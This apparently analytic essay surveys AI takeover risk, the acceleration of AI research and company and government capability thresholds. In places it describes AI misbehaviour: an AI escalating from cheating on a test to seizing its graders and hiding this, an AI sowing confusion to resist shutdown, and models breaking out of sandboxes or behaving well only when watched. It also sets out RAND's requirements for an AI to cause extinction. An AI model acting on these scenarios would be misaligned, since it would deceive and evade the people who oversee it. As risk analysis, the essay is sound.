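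Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs might take power in an abrupt coup, with little chance for people to resist. But he doubted that an AI would hide its skill until it was ready to strike, because training selects for impressive results. Giving AIs control of armed robots might hasten the coup, but he thought less than a year would separate a world full of such robots from one in which AIs worked only in research.

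The distinction between AIs that can kill us by ordinary means and AIs that can design nanosystems matters a great deal for safety if the first kind appears five years before the second, but hardly at all if the gap is a month. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress might be gradual and predictable up to some point and then jump to superintelligence. It would then be hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people.

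### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Four years later, Christiano had become much more worried about the near future. He gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke only for himself. In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AIs would decide what happens on Earth, and even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

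Christiano said that any number he gave would be a personal opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to go by. He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the chance was much lower because he didn't expect companies to move quite that fast, but he still called the risk exceptionally high.

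In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November, he said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

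Much of the change came from evidence about speed:

- Christiano believes AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. As BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026) reports, he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but attracts much more money.
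- On a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AIs went from doing under 2% acceptably to about 40% in a year, by the figures Infobae quotes from him.
- A study of progress inside the AI company Anthropic suggested that the pace there had roughly doubled. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he has little confidence in the data.

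He gave separate reasons for thinking AIs might want to take over. Training rewards them for high scores, and when developers penalize cheating, the AIs sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Some of the methods he described are ordinary and require no knowledge of molecular engineering. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could spread confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

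Only part of Christiano's warning, though, is evidence that modest AIs are dangerous. His estimate for the next year rests largely on the possibility that AIs will soon be much better than people at almost everything, and he thinks such AIs could win without nanotechnology. Someone who accepts both claims can still doubt that an AI at the level of a good human professional could overthrow a government.

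Christiano also describes how a takeover might grow out of an attempt to cheat on a test. An AI seizes the computers that grade its work, then has to hide this from the company, and then needs more control to protect what it has gained. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that many people probably don't believe this. He finds it plausible, but lists several ways it could end better. The AI might be satisfied with its high score, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time.

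### An AI that can build its own successor

An AI might also be dangerous because of what it can help create. Suppose an AI knows nothing about molecular machines and could not defeat anyone by itself, but can do the work of AI researchers. If its company uses it to build a better AI, and then uses that AI to build an even better one, a later AI may be able to design a nanosystem or do something equally dangerous. The capability threshold to worry about would then be the ability to automate AI research.

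In Yudkowsky's example, an AI escapes and builds something smarter on hacked computers. Here the AI doesn't have to escape or deceive anyone, because the company wants it to automate research. The process could be dangerous even if the first AI in the series is harmless, if its successors have bad aims and nobody notices.

A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, divides the automation of AI research into stages. Companies first build AIs that can do all the programming and engineering that research requires. Without help from those AIs, people might then need about five more years to build one that can do all of AI research, including choosing what to study. But the AIs would be helping, and if they made research five times faster, this stage would take about one year.

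The process could still stall, as Yudkowsky recognized in 1998, if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Computing power is the most obvious limit, because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run the experiments needed to test ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if experiments are what limit progress, a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. That seems too strict, since even an unoriginal assistant can write code and catch mistakes before an expensive experiment. But because they compete with experiments for chips, a million AI researchers might not be a million times as useful as one.

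In 2022, Christiano denied that an AI's ability to improve itself was a crucial threshold. He expected AIs to get better at research gradually, much as people do, and to speed up other work along the way. This is compatible with his later concern about acceleration, because a gradual process can still become very fast.

The best public evidence on whether the process has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, whose researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, though the researchers would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic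 using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. Even if that is accurate, the company's progress only doubled, so speeding up individuals' work evidently speeds up the company's overall progress much less.

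### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its own forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considers two levels of ability. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather use AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

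All of the forecasters now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

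They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, and speedups multiply, the result is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They then projected this and other trends forward in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
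| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 (median) |

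The six dates are close together, but they are not independent evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's measurements or its employees' reports, and all assume that a recent trend will continue. When the group also required its full model to match a smaller speedup in May, the date moved later.

METR's estimate is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed with many of the conclusions and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

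The estimate also concerns one company, and mainly tasks that are easy to measure, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

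The size of the revision is another reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. By November, Eli Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup as large as the one the group inferred from METR's work. The group takes this to mean that the model was badly wrong. That may be right, but a surprise that large is also some reason to doubt the new estimate.

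Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, and thinks people should have expected faster progress months earlier. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can shift the predicted date a great deal. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development.

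## The thresholds that AI companies and governments use

AI companies release more capable models every few months, and many have written down which abilities would make them add safeguards before release. Most of these thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and most are well below the ability to design a nanosystem.

Anthropic describes its original promises as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability in biology, for example, the company would have to guard it more strictly against misuse and theft. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

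The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own thresholds for these risks. One developer's framework, which METR (2025) posted, has tiers of ability for each risk, safeguards for each tier, and estimates of when the company's AI may reach the next tier.

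### What the thresholds are

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) and the EU code. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

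| | Biology | Cyber operations | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon; or replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one | None in this policy | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or doubling the rate of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High: helping novices create a known threat. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or doing all the work without people | High: removing the bottlenecks that keep attacks small. Critical: breaking into many well-defended critical systems without human help | High: as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research |
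| Google DeepMind | Helping attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Accelerating AI progress well beyond historical rates; or automating the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| EU code | No fixed level; the risk is making attacks much easier or more damaging | No fixed level; the risk is large, sophisticated attacks | No fixed level; companies consider this ability when they assess risks |

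None of the four has a threshold for nanotechnology, and the word does not appear in Anthropic's policy. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, and molecular manufacturing would fit easily among them.

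For now, though, Anthropic tests only for AI research ability. It considers this easier to assess, and thinks rapid progress in AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. If designing a nanosystem takes strong general reasoning, as Yudkowsky believes, an AI that could do it would probably have crossed the AI research threshold already. A tool that was good only at molecular design might not cross any of the thresholds.

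Anthropic covers cyber attacks in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a California law. The framework's second tier is for an AI that can carry out whole operations on its own, invent new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic doesn't think its models have reached that tier.

OpenAI seems to think it may be nearing Critical, the top level of its own scale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level. In another announcement, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

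### The research threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's AI research threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, a year would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

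Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. A day later, it updated the filing for its public share offering to say that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have applied the threshold to Mythos 5.2 itself. Anthropic's best estimate of the speedup was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic recalculated it a hundred times, 32 of the results were 2 or more, so the estimate can't rule out a doubling. Anthropic would need either a much better measurement or a rule for what to do when the answer is unclear.

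Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AIs have no dangerous goals and that even a hostile government could not use them to cause a catastrophe. It promises to delay development as needed in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make such an argument or loses the lead. If every competitor with equally advanced models can already make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

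### Help for an attacker and the conduct of the AI

The weapons thresholds are based on how much an AI could help a person who wants to do harm. The AI supplies some of the knowledge, and the person supplies the motive, the laboratory and the physical work. An AI can therefore reach these thresholds without having goals of its own, and while being much less capable than it would need to be to defeat humanity alone.

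Yudkowsky can accept thresholds this low without changing his view, because his own threshold is for an AI that could kill everyone. A terrorist with an AI's help might kill millions, which is a good reason to restrict the AI, but the survivors could still learn from the disaster and build safer models. A pathogen also could not replace the people who keep an AI's computers running.

These thresholds are therefore compatible with his, but staying below them does not show that an AI is safe in his sense. A filter that stops users from asking about weapons has little effect on what the AI does by itself inside the company that built it.

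Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the AI's own conduct. It covers AIs that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and hiding what they do. Anthropic worries that such an AI could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It thinks this applies first to AIs used within AI companies, because these AIs could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

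This threshold comes closest to the arguments that a less capable AI could take over. It requires only moderate skill because the company gives the AI so much access. OpenAI's framework has no tracked category for such conduct, but it lists autonomous replication and bypassing safety mechanisms among the risks that OpenAI is still researching.

Anthropic considers the current risk low. It raised its assessment from "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, after incidents in cybersecurity tests. For Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials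 from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in ordinary use harder to predict. An AI can also deliberately underperform on tests of knowledge, but tests of conduct are more vulnerable because an AI can pass them by behaving well only when it thinks it is being watched.

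### Anthropic's two levels for biology

Companies have more experience applying thresholds in biology than in any other field. Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for "chemical and biological".

A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. The new weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

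A model can therefore greatly help a capable team and still fall short of CB-2. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had revised the definition of CB-2 only weeks earlier, saying the change made it fit the danger it had in mind more closely (Anthropic, 2026).

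In the autumn, Anthropic made the same judgment about three more models:

- It put Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but short of CB-2, with some uncertainty.
- It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 22. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.
- It again found in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

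Such a judgment draws on tests like those of Mythos 5.2, in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on a stand-in problem, either about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

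No team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant research and mistaking minor variations for new ideas. So the model saved experts a great deal of time, but it couldn't reliably identify which plans would work, and that ability is much closer to what a rare specialist contributes.

In practice, CB-1 determines who can use the model and for what. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while biologists can apply for access to Mythos. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has already blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

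### A trial with real laboratory work

Most of these tests measure plans, answers and computer work, but Hong and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do at a laboratory bench in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a set of biological tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone.

On the trial's main measure, AI made no significant difference: 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those percentages represent about four people and five people, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate effect on completion. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62,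 so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a great deal.

The trial is good evidence that the AIs of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It's weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2, which is more than a year newer, and it has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns trained teams. It is also a reason to interpret written tests carefully, since an AI that answers laboratory questions very well may still be of limited use to someone who has never done laboratory work.

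### Whether the tests would give warning

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a crossing in time. Each model does slightly better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement isn't enough to cross the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and the danger will suddenly jump. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. He also wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

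His last point seems to me the strongest objection to the present system, because unless it is answered, a threshold is hard to tell apart from a judgment made after the results are in. Anthropic has a partial defense. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new dangers or prove too strict, and it now tries to make an overall case from all the evidence. That makes sense when tests go out of date within months, but it leaves more to the judgment of a company that wants to release its model.

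MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and says the assessment depends on tests that need a lot of human work. It says the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Trials with experts are slow and expensive, so a company that releases models every few weeks can't easily run large trials for each release.

### Limits on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not wait for such tests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach the upper limit in about a month:

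10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Governments already use computing power as a threshold for requiring developers to assess and report risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. The institute's limit is ten times lower than the EU's and is an outright ban. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would instead cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with additional thresholds for a developer's revenue and spending.

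One argument for limiting computing power is that a company can count the operations a training run will use before it starts, but can measure a dangerous ability only once the AI exists. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, that may be too late. An AI might also hide its abilities during a test, but not the number of chips that trained it.

The paper also stresses that the countries involved would not trust one another. Inspectors can track chips and check how a data center uses them. But to enforce a threshold for biology or AI research, a country would have to let a rival's experts examine its best models, and the countries would then have to agree on what the results meant.

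Computing power is a crude measure of danger, however. The limit would ban many harmless models, including any as large as GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. It could also become too lenient, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. The proposal therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. According to the proposal, the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but further advances in AI could make it less effective.

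## The case that ability alone does not give an AI power

Most thresholds in company policies are based on what the AI itself can do, such as how much it could help a biologist or speed up research. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial exception, because it also depends on how much access people have given the AI. Some researchers go much further and think the danger depends mostly on what AIs can access and how well society has prepared, so no level of intelligence is a threshold by itself.

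### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea.

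A passage that the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes calls intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and splits them into capability and power. Capability is roughly how well an AI performs tasks, and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. A program that drafts contracts better than any lawyer has no power if nobody signs them, but a much cruder program that controls a dam's floodgates has some, because it can flood a valley.

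Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, and most of the power people have gained since then comes from knowledge and tools. Those tools now include AI, so an AI that easily outperforms an unaided person may have a much smaller advantage over a person using AI.

On this account, AIs would have to become very capable and then turn that capability into power to take over. People who expect a takeover tend to think the second step will be hard to prevent, so they concentrate on giving AIs good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the second step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy an AI, not when a company develops it. That gives companies, governments and individuals many opportunities to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power also lie outside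 it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that rewrites its code to think twice as fast still has no factory, and a bank will still require proof of who owns an account.

They even think that controlling AIs whose aims are bad "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. This bold claim is separate from the distinction between capability and power. Someone can agree that a capable AI needs access to do harm and still doubt that people will manage to restrict that access.

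The line between development and deployment is also less clear than it was. Before AI companies release their best models, they use them to write code and run experiments, so an AI can have a good deal of access while its developer is still testing it. This is the setting where Anthropic worries most about sabotage.

### Rapid progress and slow institutions

Many readers took the 2025 essay as a prediction that AI would disappoint, and interest in it surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they expected the effects of AI to be slow even if its capabilities advanced rapidly. They thought neither a disappointing product nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

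In November 2026, they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research nonprofit called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable AI becomes.

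Their chart of opinions has two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. They place many AI company leaders in the same corner as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups expect a superintelligence to overcome the obstacles easily. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously.

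Their example is medicine. Even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They accept this but also ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe. The obstacles that slow AI's benefits are therefore partly a matter of choice. So are the obstacles that slow an AI with bad aims, and a country that removes obstacles to get the benefits sooner may also remove some of its protection.

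Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can grade and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of research ability, though it covers only the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

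They expect highly capable models to be widely available, including to people who will remove the safeguards, so they want other defenses in addition to alignment. These include monitoring and restricting AIs whose aims may be bad, and securing the systems an attacker would target, such as power grids. They consider resilience, the ability to limit the damage when other defenses fail, the most neglected defense.

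If ability alone does not give an AI power, preparation can raise the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous. The same AI might bring down a country with weak computer security and no spare equipment, but only inconvenience one that could isolate the damage and recover within days. However, resilience only helps if people survive the disaster and can recover. If an AI could defeat even a well-prepared society, there would be no recovery, and Yudkowsky's problem of the first critical try would remain.

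### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, approached the question from the other end. They started with human extinction and asked what an AI would need to cause it. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

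His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, since a few thousand survivors might eventually restore the species.

They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all.
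- **Disease.** The team could not rule this out. A disease that killed 99.99% of its victims would still leave about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people alive, even if it infected everyone. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them could leave people nowhere to live.

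The last route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called it a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. They also noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these things:

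1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Intelligence would help most with persuasion and concealment. The second and fourth requirements depend much more on what exists in the world. To spread a disease, an AI would need people to help it or robots capable of a wide range of physical work. As the disease killed the people who ran the power stations, the AI's own computers would almost certainly shut down before it could find the survivors. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines are supposed to solve this problem.

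An AI could therefore become more dangerous without becoming cleverer, if people filled the world with machines it could use. According to another RAND paper, a software update might one day make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Its writers think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly.

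Nanotechnology was not one of the three routes, and Vermeer mentions it only as something other people expect a superintelligence to use. A working nanosystem could meet the second and fourth requirements at once, and might also reach isolated survivors. RAND's findings about nuclear weapons and disease therefore hardly apply to an AI that has one.

The case for rapid extinction seems to depend heavily on some technology like molecular machines. If those are impossible, an AI would need another way to do without people, such as large numbers of ordinary robots, and people would probably notice someone building them.

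### Grace's argument about people with tools

Even an AI that could act in the world would face opposition from people with institutions and AIs of their own. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She uses "superhuman" to describe an AI only somewhat more capable than the most capable person, which is much weaker than a superintelligence.

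She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice's time and his. A human-level AI without a society would be in Alice's position and could do almost nothing.

An AI can read much of what people have learned, and Grace guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating. But much of what a person can do depends on being able to own things, sign contracts and hold a job, and people may not give AIs the same rights. If companies own the AIs and sell their work, the money goes to the companies.

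Being cleverer than any one person is also very different from being cleverer than a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, a mathematician whom other scientists regarded with awe. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project, since it would have to match the whole workforce.

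She makes an exception for fields in which the best individual matters most. If no person can solve a certain mathematical problem, the first AI that can has surpassed everyone, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. The rapid progress that alarmed Christiano in 2026 was in mathematics, so it doesn't follow that AIs will advance as quickly in projects that need a hundred thousand people with laboratories and factories.

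Grace also argues that human ability keeps rising because people use AI. An AI artist would have been far faster than any human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators of late 2022. An AI acting on its own still has some advantages over a person with an equally capable tool, because it can consider the final goal at every stage and loses no time passing work between person and tool. Grace thinks these delays matter most in brief tasks and fast-changing situations, and least in large projects such as scientific research.

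Designing a nanosystem would be a very large project. If an AI could do it alone, people with similar AIs might be able to do it at about the same time, or at least prepare defenses. That helps only if they can trust their AIs. If they rely on copies of the model that is working against them, they may have no advantage.

Other advantages, including money, allies and a reputation for honesty, can also outweigh intelligence. Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats, and estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The earnings evidence is weak because it comes from people who mostly obey the law and aren't trying to seize power, but it suggests that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, even among people with similar legal rights.

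Grace's argument works best against the idea that one slightly superhuman AI could quickly take over. She thinks that AIs might well succeed if their combined thinking matched that of a million human civilizations, and that the outcome depends on how much of that thinking they direct toward gaining power. Karnofsky's argument from hundreds of millions of copies is largely compatible with hers, since that many copies could amount to a society. In 2022 she concluded overall that extinction caused by AI is a reasonable concern, but that she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

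### How people might lose control gradually

According to all of these arguments, people have some security as long as they decide what AIs may do. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why people might give up that control without any AI seizing it.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content even when it would rather ignore them. If AIs can do the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Laws and elections may survive for a while, but the people who rely on them will have less bargaining power.

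Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue may write rules that favor the companies. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, or even to get what they need to live.

*The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's own views, describes how this could begin. A company's AIs do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If competitors do the same, people lose control of the economy through a long series of sensible business decisions.

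These steps require only that AIs be good and cheap enough to replace people in enough important jobs. The AIs would not need to be able to defeat humanity, design a nanosystem or even disobey an order. No single model's release would be decisive, and a company that tested each new model for dangerous abilities might find nothing wrong.

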